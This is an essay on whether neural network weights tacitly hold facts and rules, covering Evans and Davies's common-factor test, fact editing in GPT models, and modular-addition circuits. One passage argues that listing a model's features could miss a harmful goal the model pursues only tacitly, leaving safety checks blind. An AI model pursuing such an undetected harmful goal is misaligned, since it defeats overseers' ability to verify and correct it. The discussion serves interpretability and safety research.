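Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, attributes content to weights without requiring them to resemble anything. For Shea, a representation is explicit if the computation operates on it, so the pattern of activations across a layer is explicit. The weights hold information tacitly, in the network's dispositions to go from one pattern to another. For example, they might hold the information that inputs of a certain kind are probably pictures of dogs. The network can use this information only by producing the activation patterns that the disposition connects.

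Shea distinguishes two kinds of step between representations. A content-specific step is reliable only because of the particular things represented. For example, going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because of what dogs are like, and the same step wouldn't be reliable for parrots. The other kind of step doesn't depend on the particular things represented. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" would work just as well for robins. Shea thinks the steps between a trained network's layers are often content-specific. For instance, an analysis of one image classifier suggests that it turns particular arrangements of edges into particular shapes, and later into parts of objects. But he also mentions evidence that some parts of transformers do more general jobs, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing.

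This distinction affects what weights can plausibly represent. Shea argues that a system's specific disposition records that its environment was one way rather than another. If dogs had been silent, training would have produced different weights, so the actual weights can reasonably be said to carry information about dogs. By contrast, the small network's first layer subtracts one value from the other whatever the values are, and equal numbers have a difference of zero in any environment. Its weights reflect the task its designers chose, but they don't record a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. Shea's argument therefore supports the claim that weights represent particular facts much better than the claim that they represent a general rule like the one about sameness.

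Because the same weights support many dispositions at once, training a network on something new can destroy what it learned before. Shea also discusses an argument by Gallistel and King about remembering the past. If the right response depends on the last six observations, and each could be any of ten things, there are a million possible sequences, and a system that relies only on dispositions needs a disposition for each one. With a separate memory, the system can instead store each observation, retrieve it when needed, and add new ones without disturbing the old.

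A transformer may have several kinds of vehicle at once. Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* argues against looking for a single kind, and distinguishes the content stored in weights from the content of activations. Activations can themselves represent in more than one way, since a direction in activation space can represent a property and the distance between two activations can represent a relation between two things.

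For Mallory, a relation counts only if some operation in the system exploits it. An attention layer compares the activations at different words by taking dot products, so how close two activations are affects what the model does next. A recurrent network, an older design, compresses everything it has read into one list of numbers and has no operation for comparing the items inside. Relations between those items would not represent anything for the network, even if an outside observer could see them. Fan-ins meet this condition because a unit's response depends on the relative sizes of its incoming weights.

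### What a list of features leaves out

Interpretability researchers who look for content in activations often describe it in terms of features, meaning directions in the space of activations. They commonly find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction stands for something people can understand by itself. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely.

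A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued against this hypothesis in 2024, using Dennett's idea of tacit representation. His example was a machine deciding where a knight can move. The machine may well have an internal representation of the chessboard, but it still has to work out the knight's moves on that board, which is much the same problem. Looking up a stored rule would only start the familiar regress. The knowledge of how knights move might therefore belong to a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, with no feature for it.

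His other chess example was AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations of the game. It might choose move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found that the positions following A were better on average. Some state has to register that choice, but no single state has the reason for it as its content, and the reason would not show up in the network's activations for any one position. An analyst could still reconstruct much of the reason from the explicit running totals that the search program keeps for the moves it explores. The researcher doubted that a language model's weights contain a literal tree search, although others have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks.

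A list of features can also mislead when the features are real. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately and combines them as needed. It has six features, but a large enough autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The longer list would look more thorough but hide that the model represents colour and shape separately. Other features might be impossible to label from the list alone. For example, a model might count how often it has repeated a step, as many programs do, and that counter wouldn't correspond to anything in the text the model reads or writes.

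These problems matter for AI safety because some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Such a check would miss a goal that the model holds only tacitly. Bacteria behave much as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do it through many separate behaviours and have no internal state that represents the goal. If a model came to pursue a harmful outcome in the same way, every feature on the list could be harmless. Finding no dangerous features therefore wouldn't show that the model is safe, though the list could still reveal dangerous features that do exist.

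In a later review of his own essay, the researcher wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He thought the regress had probably always been a decisive objection to the idea that every feature has a clear meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how it understands the feature. He considered it more defensible, though still doubtful, that directions are a model's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them.

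He was right to be more confident in rejecting the claim that everything a model knows has its own feature, since one exception is enough to refute it. But we can't tell from the regress which processing works without a stored rule. When researchers say that a model knows the knight's move tacitly, they may only mean that they haven't found the state that represents it. Someone who examined the small network one unit at a time would find no unit for the sameness of the first pair and might decide that the network registers it only tacitly, even though h₁ and h₂ together register it explicitly. In a transformer, the missing state could be a relation between activations, as Mallory suggests, which a list of single directions would omit.

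Sometimes we know enough about a system to rule out a hidden state that bears the content. Dennett tells of a programmer who said of a chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program mentioned doing so. Cummins suggested, according to Chandler, that such a program might prefer both to move its less valuable pieces and to make aggressive moves. Early in the game those pieces have few aggressive moves available, so the program would soon bring out the stronger ones. If so, the tendency comes from the two preferences and the rules of chess, and there is no hidden state about queens to find. The programmer couldn't remove the tendency without changing how the program plays in other ways. Ramsey would still call it a mere disposition.

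Researchers haven't explained most of a large language model's abilities this completely. Calling the knowledge behind those abilities tacit is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers could refute by finding a state that carries the content and that later processing uses. Anyone certifying the model as safe can't wait for such a finding and has to allow for harmful tendencies that no known feature represents.

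## Testing whether a fixed circuit holds a rule

The claim that a model knows something tacitly should rest on positive evidence, not just on a failure to find a state that carries it. The philosophers Gareth Evans (1981) and Martin Davies (1987, 1989, 1990) worked out what that evidence would look like. They wanted a standard stricter than conforming to a rule but less demanding than storing a statement of it, and they looked for it in how the causes of a system's behaviour are organised.

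### Twenty states or a hundred

Evans imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine freely to form 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of what its speakers know. One is a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has 21 axioms. Ten specify who each name refers to (*a* refers to John, for instance), ten specify what each predicate applies to (*F* applies to anyone bald), and the last makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to whoever its name refers to. Both theories give all 100 sentences the same meanings, so, as with Quine's two Danish grammars, we can't tell from the speakers' use of the language which theory describes what is going on inside them.

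Evans thought the causes of speakers' judgements could show which theory is right about them. On his account, a speaker who tacitly knows that *a* refers to John has an inner state that combines with her state for any predicate she knows. Combined with her state for *F*, which means "is bald", it causes her to judge that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The 21-axiom theory is right about her if she has twenty such states, each of which helps to explain her grasp of ten sentences. (The last axiom needs no separate state, because the other states are defined partly by how names and predicates combine.) The list is right about her if she has 100 separate states, one for each sentence.

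If a speaker has met *a* in some sentences and *G* in others, and understands *Ga* the first time she hears it, she probably has a state for each part. If an illness takes away her understanding of *Fa*, and she tends to lose other sentences containing *a* or *F* along with it, that is also evidence for such states.

Evans denied that these states are beliefs. A rat that has been sick after eating some food will avoid it, and we might say it believes that the food is poisonous. But a person with that belief could also keep the food from her family, slip it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. Likewise, the speaker's state for *a* leads only to judgements about sentences containing *a*, whatever she wants. Wright suspects that this argument is decisive. It fits the small network,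 whose first-layer weights only subtract. Tacit knowledge in this sense therefore requires much less than belief, and a network could have it without wanting or thinking anything.

### Davies's three conditions

Budding presents Davies's general version of the test as three conditions, which we can treat as steps:

1. Describe what the inputs and outputs mean, and look for a pattern. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Many differently worded inputs concern the Eiffel Tower, and for all of them the answer is "Paris".
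2. Look for a causal common factor, which is one internal mechanism that produces all the input-output transitions that share the pattern. A network that had memorised every sentence separately would have a separate mechanism for each.
3. Find the property of the inputs that engages this mechanism, such as a group of input units that is active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. Davies calls this condition syntactic structure, but by "syntactic" he means any physical property of an input that determines its effects.

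If we describe the small network's inputs as pairs and its outputs as verdicts, replacing an equal first pair with an unequal one always changes the verdict, while replacing (0,0) with (1,1), or (1,0) with (0,1), never does. The obvious candidate for a common factor is the first pair's difference detector, which consists of h₁, h₂ and the weights that lead into them. We can test this by setting the detector's four non-zero weights to zero, which keeps h₁ and h₂ at 0 for every input, and counting the verdicts that change.

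| Change | Verdicts that flip | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep h₁ and h₂ at 0 | 8 of 16 | All those with an unequal first pair |
| Keep h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0 | 8 of 16 | All those with an equal first pair |
| Keep only h₁ at 0 | 4 of 16 | Those that begin with (1,0) |
| Keep h₃ and h₄ at 0 | 8 of 16 | All those with an unequal second pair |
| Delete one row of a printed list of verdicts | 1 of 16 (loses its verdict) | The input in that row |

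Disabling the detector doesn't affect the eight inputs with an equal first pair, because h₁ and h₂ are already 0 for them. Holding h₁ at 1 does affect them, because the network then treats every first pair as unequal and gets exactly those eight wrong. Together, the two interventions show that all sixteen verdicts depend on the detector. The printed list gives the same verdicts, but nothing in it has a comparable effect.

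The detector responds to a relation between two input values, x₁ and x₂. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have no value in common, so no single input unit could mark a pair as equal. But x₁ and x₂ are equal in both pairs, and because the weights subtract one from the other, this equality determines how the detector responds. That makes equality a "syntactic" property in Davies's broad sense.

So the network passes the test for a rule about whether the first pair is the same, but fails the test for a rule about sameness in general. With the first detector disabled, the network still reports a match exactly when the second pair's values are equal, so it can still compare that pair. By this standard, its two sets of subtracting weights hold two rules rather than one.

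A different design could hold a rule while giving the same outputs on all sixteen inputs. Suppose a network passed each pair in turn through the same two units and stored the results. Damage to those units would then impair its comparison of either pair, and the network would have a common factor for sameness wherever the pair appeared. Transformers use the same weights at every word position, so they could at least have common factors of this general kind.

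We have to specify a pattern before asking whether a circuit holds a rule about sameness, because a circuit can pass the test for one pattern and fail it for a broader pattern that includes the first.

### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

The table also shows a problem with the test. Disabling h₁ alone flips only the four verdicts on inputs that begin with (1,0). If the two pairs' detectors count as separate mechanisms because we can damage one without the other, then apparently h₁ and h₂ should too, one for each kind of unequal pair. If we can instead treat h₁ and h₂ as one mechanism, it isn't clear why we can't treat the whole first layer as one mechanism for sameness in general. We could even group the eight rows of the printed list that have an unequal first pair into a component, and deleting it would remove eight verdicts.

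Wright noticed a similar gap in Evans's proposal. Evans needed to count the states of a speaker's brain, but it was unclear what would make two such states the same or different.

A reasonable solution is to look at what later processing does with the parts. In Geiger and colleagues' network, the weights from h₁ are +1, −1, +1 and 0, and those from h₂ are the same, so the second layer can't distinguish a first pair of (1,0) from one of (0,1). The weights from h₃ and h₄ are −1, +1, 0 and +1, so the second layer does distinguish a difference in the first pair from a difference in the second. This is a reason to group h₁ with h₂ but not with h₃ and h₄. The rows of the printed list aren't connected in this way, because no later step combines them.

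This solution makes the answer depend on the layer. Because p and q have the same effect on the output unit, its activity shows only whether exactly one pair was unequal, not which one. That seems acceptable, since a mismatch consists of exactly one unequal pair. Still, a researcher who claims to have found a common factor should say where in the network the paths converge, and few networks will have exactly equal outgoing weights. In a trained network, two units might have nearly the same effects on one later unit but quite different effects on another, so whether to count them as one mechanism would be a matter of degree.

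### When the same word has different codes

Davies thought that most neural networks would fail. He objected that in networks with distributed representation, each item corresponds to a pattern of activation across many units, and context can alter that pattern. The pattern for "coffee" may therefore differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If it does, the inputs about coffee share no single property, so nothing guarantees that they all engage the same mechanism. Davies argued that without that guarantee, such a network couldn't have a common factor for facts about coffee, and so couldn't have tacit knowledge of them.

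Budding replies that inputs can engage one mechanism without sharing an identical property, as long as the network places inputs with similar meanings close together in its embedding space. This is the space in which a language model encodes words as lists of numbers. Inputs that start close together tend to go through similar processing. In some experiments, researchers edited a fact in a language model and found that the change carried over to paraphrases. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that inputs with similar meanings engage one mechanism, but she admits that it is hard to confirm that the processing paths are identical.

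For single words, Budding could have made a stronger reply. A transformer starts by looking up a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The initial list for "coffee" is the same in every sentence, apart from a marker of position that some models add, and context changes it only in later layers. Davies's strict condition may therefore hold at the start. The difficulty remains if the mechanism that uses facts about coffee takes its input from a middle layer, where context has already changed the list. It also remains for paraphrases that share no words.

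Nearness doesn't fully solve this, because inputs can be close together for the wrong reason. A model will probably put the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate fairly near each other, because both are famous European monuments and texts discuss them in similar ways. Yet the model needs different mechanisms, or at least different settings of one mechanism, to answer "Paris" for one and "Berlin" for the other. The test should therefore be whether the network's later processing separates them.

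The small network also shows that a common factor can work without nearness. As points on a plane, the equal pairs (0,0) and (1,1) are about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 away from both unequal pairs. The network still classifies all four correctly. Its first hidden layer maps both equal pairs to (0,0), but it maps the unequal pairs to (1,0) and (0,1), which are still further from each other than from (0,0). The unequal pairs get the same value only when the second layer adds h₁ and h₂. Budding offers nearness as a sufficient condition for language models, so this isn't a counterexample to her argument, but it does suggest that we should test for the common factor directly and use nearness as a clue to where to look.

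In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) proposed a related idea, that the items with content in a distributed network are clusters of activation patterns rather than individual patterns or units. Slightly different patterns for "coffee" could then count as the same item, just as different people's handwriting can produce the same letter. Shea requires that these items be identifiable by what is inside the system and correspond to causal processes there, so a cluster that only an outside observer could use wouldn't count. This requirement is closer to Davies's original condition than nearness alone, because two patterns in the same cluster have to do the same job.

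A critic writing in *Synthese* in 1998 also objected that Davies's standard puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, because on Davies's view neither has common factors. That seems wrong, since a lookup table has a separate entry for each case, whereas a distributed network uses the same weights for many cases. The critic proposed revising the condition and linked the revision to the idea that one physical basis can support many dispositions. For example, the free electrons in copper explain why it conducts both electricity and heat well.

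The revision captures a real difference, but sharing alone is too weak a requirement. The small network's output weights contribute to all sixteen verdicts. If that made them a common factor for every pattern in those verdicts, they would count as holding a rule about the first pair, a rule about the second pair and any other rule that fits. The same would be true of a network in which every weight affected every output. Budding avoids this by also requiring selectivity. A common factor for facts about the Eiffel Tower should affect all the outputs that depend on those facts and not affect unrelated ones. In distributed networks selectivity too will be a matter of degree, because one unit often takes part in several unrelated processes. Budding also allows that a common factor might be spread over several layers, in which case searching only one layer would find only part of it.

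### Whether the common factor has content

If a circuit passes, Wright asks why we should describe it with the 21 axioms, which are about what words mean. We could instead keep the list of 100 sentence meanings and add that one physical state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of all the sentences containing *a*. This describes the same causal structure and predicts the same pattern of learning and loss, without crediting the state with knowledge that *a* refers to John.

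The small network raised the same doubt, since we could predict its verdicts from its arithmetic alone. A semantic description is more useful when the inputs are language. The inputs "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to" and "Gustave Eiffel's iron landmark stands in" look quite different, and the simplest description of what they share is that both are about the Eiffel Tower. If a researcher disables a mechanism and wants to predict which other sentences the model will now get wrong, including sentences nobody has tried, she will have to group them by what they mean. A list of physical causes would be much less useful to her. This shows only that she needs to know what the sentences are about, not that the mechanism between the sentences and the answer has a meaning of its own.

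Budding follows Davies in requiring only inputs and outputs to have meaning, and says that common factors "might, but need not" have semantic descriptions. She also distinguishes a metaphysical sense of "tacit", in which the structures that guide a system's behaviour can't be given a semantic description even in principle. On her account, a network could therefore have tacit knowledge without containing any circuit that we could describe as representing something. The test is therefore useful for finding out how a network's processing is organised, but it is a poor guide to what the weights represent.

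The 1998 critic also suggested that implicit rules might be psychologically real without causing anything. For the small network, this would mean that the sameness rule correctly describes how the first pair's detector is organised, but only the subtraction causes the network's behaviour. Someone who takes this view can answer Ramsey's complaint only by giving up the idea that content explains behaviour by causing it.

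The small network also shows how much the attributed content depends on the description we start with. On inputs of 0s and 1s, a pair is unequal exactly when it contains an odd number of 1s, so the difference detector is an equally good common factor for the pattern "the first pair contains an odd number of 1s". The absence of a unit that counts 1s is a weaker reason to reject the counting rule than it seemed, because a system can determine whether a total is odd or even by doing so for each half and comparing the results. The interventions give the same results under both descriptions, and only inputs other than 0s and 1s distinguish them. For example, the detector registers a difference for the pair (2,0), which is unequal but contains no 1s.

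Even with other inputs, the test doesn't distinguish the sameness rule from the ratio rule with its limit of 199. Both rules rely on the same detectors, and disabling a detector doesn't show which rule the network was supposed to follow. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) attributes to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky a view on which there may be nothing more to find out. On this view, a neat rule describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws describe ordinary motion well without being exactly true. Knowledge of the rule, explicit or tacit, doesn't cause the behaviour. The sameness rule would be an idealisation that works until one difference becomes far larger than the other. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the knowledge.

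The test does exclude the rule about which of two numbers is larger. No pattern in the verdicts depends on order, so there is no such pattern for a common factor to produce.

### A digestive enzyme

Davies's standard is stricter than the premise that anything whose behaviour reliably fits a regularity represents it. The printed list fails because it has no common factor. Planets and falling stones fail because their positions and speeds don't represent anything. But trypsin, an enzyme in the small intestine, cuts thousands of different proteins in the same pattern, next to the building blocks lysine and arginine. One mechanism produces all the cuts, and a chemical that blocks it prevents them all. The inputs also share a property that engages the mechanism, since lysine and arginine both carry a positive charge, which fits a negatively charged pocket in the enzyme. Trypsin is a clearer example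 of a causal common factor than anything researchers are likely to find in a language model.

Trypsin fails the test only because proteins and their fragments don't mean anything, so its inputs and outputs can't be described semantically. Davies doesn't explain in detail what it takes for an input or output to have meaning, and Budding deliberately leaves the question open too. For language models, she relies on the conventional meanings that words have because of how people use them.

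If meaning can come from people's use, an enzyme can acquire it. Many test strips for diabetics contain glucose oxidase, which reacts with the glucose in a drop of blood to produce a reading. The patient takes the reading to show her blood sugar. We can say that the blood carries information about her sugar level and the reading represents it, and the enzyme is the common factor that connects the two for every sample. The enzyme therefore appears to qualify as tacitly holding a rule relating them, even though it reacts with glucose just as it did in the mould it came from. The 0s and 1s in the small network represent faces or arrows only because somebody decided that they should, which weakens the objection that a drop of blood carries information but isn't a representation.

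Requiring a biological function, as de Sousa would, excludes the test strip but not trypsin, which exists because of its role in digestion. We can still exclude trypsin only because its inputs and outputs lack meaning. To exclude enzymes for a principled reason, we would need an account of what gives a system's inputs and outputs their content, and the test for common factors assumes we already have one.

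## Looking for facts and rules in trained weights

Language models suit Davies's test better than enzymes do, because the models' inputs and outputs are words, which already have meanings. To test whether a model tacitly holds the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we can change the mechanism that seems to produce that answer and see which other answers change.

### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They began with causal tracing. They gave a GPT model a prompt about a subject and recorded its activations, then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the encoding of the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they put the recorded activations back, a few at a time, to see which ones restored the right answer. Apart from activations close to the output, those that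 helped most came from multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

They concluded that those layers look up facts about the subject, and they edited the weights there. If k is the list of activations that the layer computes for the subject, its second weight matrix W turns k into Wk. We can make it produce a chosen output v instead by adding a correction:

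W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying out shows that W′k = v and that any input at right angles to k gets the same output as before. Meng and colleagues used a refined version that also limits changes to the layer's outputs for its most common inputs. In the example that Budding retells, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. It also gave this answer to similar prompts, and it wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

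This was weaker evidence than it seemed that the edited layers had stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation between how strongly tracing pointed to a layer and how well edits to that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little.

The small network shows how this can happen. We disabled the first pair's detector by zeroing its incoming weights. Zeroing its outgoing weights instead flips the same eight verdicts, even though the detector still works. So an edit can succeed anywhere it can intercept the result.

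So a successful edit doesn't show that the edited weights, or any single mechanism, held the fact beforehand. But the correction has its full effect only when the layer receives something close to k, so if it changes the answer for many wordings, those wordings probably produce similar activations at that point. This is evidence for Davies's third condition, that the inputs share a property that could engage one mechanism, but only indirect evidence for the mechanism itself.

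A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin would also conclude that it is in Germany. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects and often test them with the RippleEdits benchmark. *SUIT* (2025) introduces an editing method of the same name and reports its accuracy after 100 single edits, along with that of two other methods. One of these is MEMIT, a successor to the method of Meng and colleagues.

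| What the question requires | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, with the subject worded differently | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A further fact about the new answer (Berlin is in Germany) | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| A logical consequence (if A is B's brother, B is A's sibling) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Reaching the edited fact from a different subject | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

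The two newer methods handle rewording perfectly but do badly on logical consequences, which *ChainEdit* (2025) also calls the most challenging category. The row of zeros is harder to interpret, because three methods could all fail every time if there were very few questions of that type. Even the better scores may overstate how well the methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) found that for 31.9% of the benchmark's test questions about consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model could get them right by copying.

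A newer method does better on longer chains of reasoning, partly because it is given more information. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tested LLaMA3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 200 chains of two to four steps. Its method beat the strongest rival by 9.4% on average and by 15.8% on four-step chains. Every method in the comparison also received the other changed facts along each chain. This is a sensible way to update a model, but the results don't show whether one edit would have carried over by itself.

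These results fit a mechanism that links the tower to its city across many wordings, but they don't suggest that the model uses the same mechanism for what follows from the tower's location, such as which country it is in. This isn't very surprising, because training texts say separately that the tower is in Paris and that it is in France, and a model can learn to predict both sentences without deriving either from the other. By Evans's standard, the edited state is closer to the rat's aversion than to a belief, since it affects a narrow set of answers and doesn't combine freely with the other things the model has learned.

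### Adding on a circle

Facts make awkward test cases because a model can learn the same fact many times over. Arithmetic with a small set of numbers is a cleaner test, since researchers can check every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

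They found that the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network's calculation then has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these with the identities
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give every candidate answer c the score
cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

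The score in step 3 equals cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

An ordinary clock face makes this easy to follow. Take 9 + 5, with 12 hours and k = 1, so that each hour is 30°. Nine o'clock is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five o'clock is at 150°, with cosine −0.866 and sine 0.5. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum: 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
sine of the sum: (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

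These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for two o'clock. In step 3, the candidate 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency would score the right answer's neighbours almost as high as the right answer, so the network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. The five waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

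The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The weights that turn the last hidden layer into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along those directions, the sine or cosine of the sum explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions, the network's error fell by half. When they removed only those ten, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

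The same network also shows the difference between conformity and a common factor during training. It memorised its training examples within about 1,400 passes through the data, long before it could add new pairs. To test what its correct answers depended on, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the network's scores at different stages. Early on, this barely harmed its performance on the training examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the deletion did increasing harm, although the intact network's accuracy on those examples hardly changed. By roughly 14,000 passes, the network had discarded most of its memorised answers and could add nearly all the pairs it had never seen.

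On the training pairs, the network at first resembled our printed list of verdicts and later had a mechanism that worked for every pair. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the term "principled understanding" for this kind of change, in which a compact circuit replaces memorised facts. The word "understanding" is disputable, but the change is real, and the network's answers to the training examples wouldn't have revealed it.

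### Whether the network holds the identity

The trained network has explicit states for the sine and cosine of the sum, because later weights use them. It has no such state for the identities in step 2. The best argument that it represents these identities is that its weights hold them tacitly, and even that claim needs some qualification.

The network probably does not hold the identities as one rule. Nanda and colleagues found that in 433 of the 512 hidden units, a single frequency accounts for most of each unit's activity. For 44 of these units, that frequency is 14, and their connections to the output carry only that frequency. So the network applies the same identities five times, using largely separate units and connections, much as the small network has separate detectors for its two pairs. By Davies's standard, the network therefore has five narrow rules, each about one frequency.

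The network also follows the identities only approximately. For the small network, we had no good reason to prefer the sameness rule to the ratio rule that reproduced its mistakes. Here we do have a reason to prefer the exact formula, because the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The network's departures from the formula make it worse by the measure used in training, so it is reasonable to call them errors.

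That gives us a standard of correctness but, as with the heart, it doesn't give us content. Shea's argument doesn't establish content either, because a trigonometric identity would hold in any environment. We can say that the weights carry out the identity and that training selected them for doing so, but nothing in these experiments shows that they also represent it.

### Clocks and pizzas

Another network can compute the same sums by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Networks with a standard attention layer, which can in effect multiply its inputs, seemed to use the method above, which the paper calls the clock. Networks whose attention was fixed so that it could only average the two inputs used a different method, which the paper calls the pizza.

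The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 + 5 on the ordinary clock, the midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies inside the circle in the direction 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is two o'clock again. But the midpoint lies closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart, and the scores shrink with it. The formula is

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × clock score

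| Sum (answer 2) | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors, which the pizza network reduces by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

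Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the right answer varied among pairs the same distance apart, compared with its variation overall. This ratio was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network, so distance explains most of the variation only in the pizza network. Small changes to the two inputs' encodings had almost identical effects on the scores in the pizza network (a similarity of 99%) but not in the clock network (33%), as we would expect if the pizza network adds its inputs and the clock network multiplies them.

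If behaviour means the top-scoring answer, these networks behave alike but compute differently, as people often say. But the 0.17 and 0.85 come entirely from the networks' output scores, so a finer description of the outputs was enough to suggest that the mechanisms differ. Whether two systems conform to the same rule depends on how finely we describe their outputs.

Even the pizza explanation relied on conformity at one point. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the doubling step by running every input through the multilayer perceptron and examining the outputs. This shows that the layer's behaviour fits the rule "double the angle", but not how its weights produce that behaviour. The later paper argues that the layer carries out a kind of numerical integration, in which many units each contribute a small part of the result.

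Two papers from 2025 dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat them as versions of one procedure. In their account, each unit responds to a set of answers that are close together at its frequency, and the network finds the answer where these sets overlap. They compare this to a search algorithm that stays the same whether a programmer stores its data in a list or a queue.

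Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that clocks are possible in theory but don't arise naturally. They examined the inputs to the hidden units, before the non-linear step, in networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed clock and the pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc rather than a circle, which is the pattern that adding the two encodings produces.

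If they are right, researchers misdescribed the first step of one of the best-understood circuits in the field. I still hesitate to call the two networks identical, because matching first layers don't explain why their scores depend so differently on distance. The two views may describe the networks at different levels. Both kinds of network hold a common factor for addition at a given frequency, but they may differ in the details of how they compute it. Anyone who claims that the weights hold a particular rule therefore has to specify how much of that detail belongs to the rule.

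The circular scheme also appears outside these small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometric pattern in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Orbits without forces

A network has little room to succeed at modular addition on pairs it hasn't seen without learning the right structure, but it has much more room in physical prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

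Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the force acting on a planet. A model that already worked with forces should learn this task easily and extend the law correctly to new cases.

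The predicted forces were inaccurate, and when the researchers used a program to search for a short formula that fitted them, it returned a complicated expression that made no physical sense. Different samples of solar systems produced different expressions. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the failure.

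So the model's predictions conformed to Newton's law, but the model made little use of the law. It need not have memorised its orbits, though. Kepler could describe a planet's path as an ellipse without knowing about gravitational force, and a model that sees enough past positions could do something similar. Such a model might well have a common factor for orbits of a certain shape, which the force test wouldn't detect.

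The test is also indirect, because it measures how easily the model learns new tasks, not how it produced its original predictions. A model could compute something equivalent to a force in a form that a little extra training can't make use of. Still, given this result, accurate orbits are no longer evidence that the weights represent Newton's law, and anyone who claims they do needs other evidence.

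### Taking the weights apart

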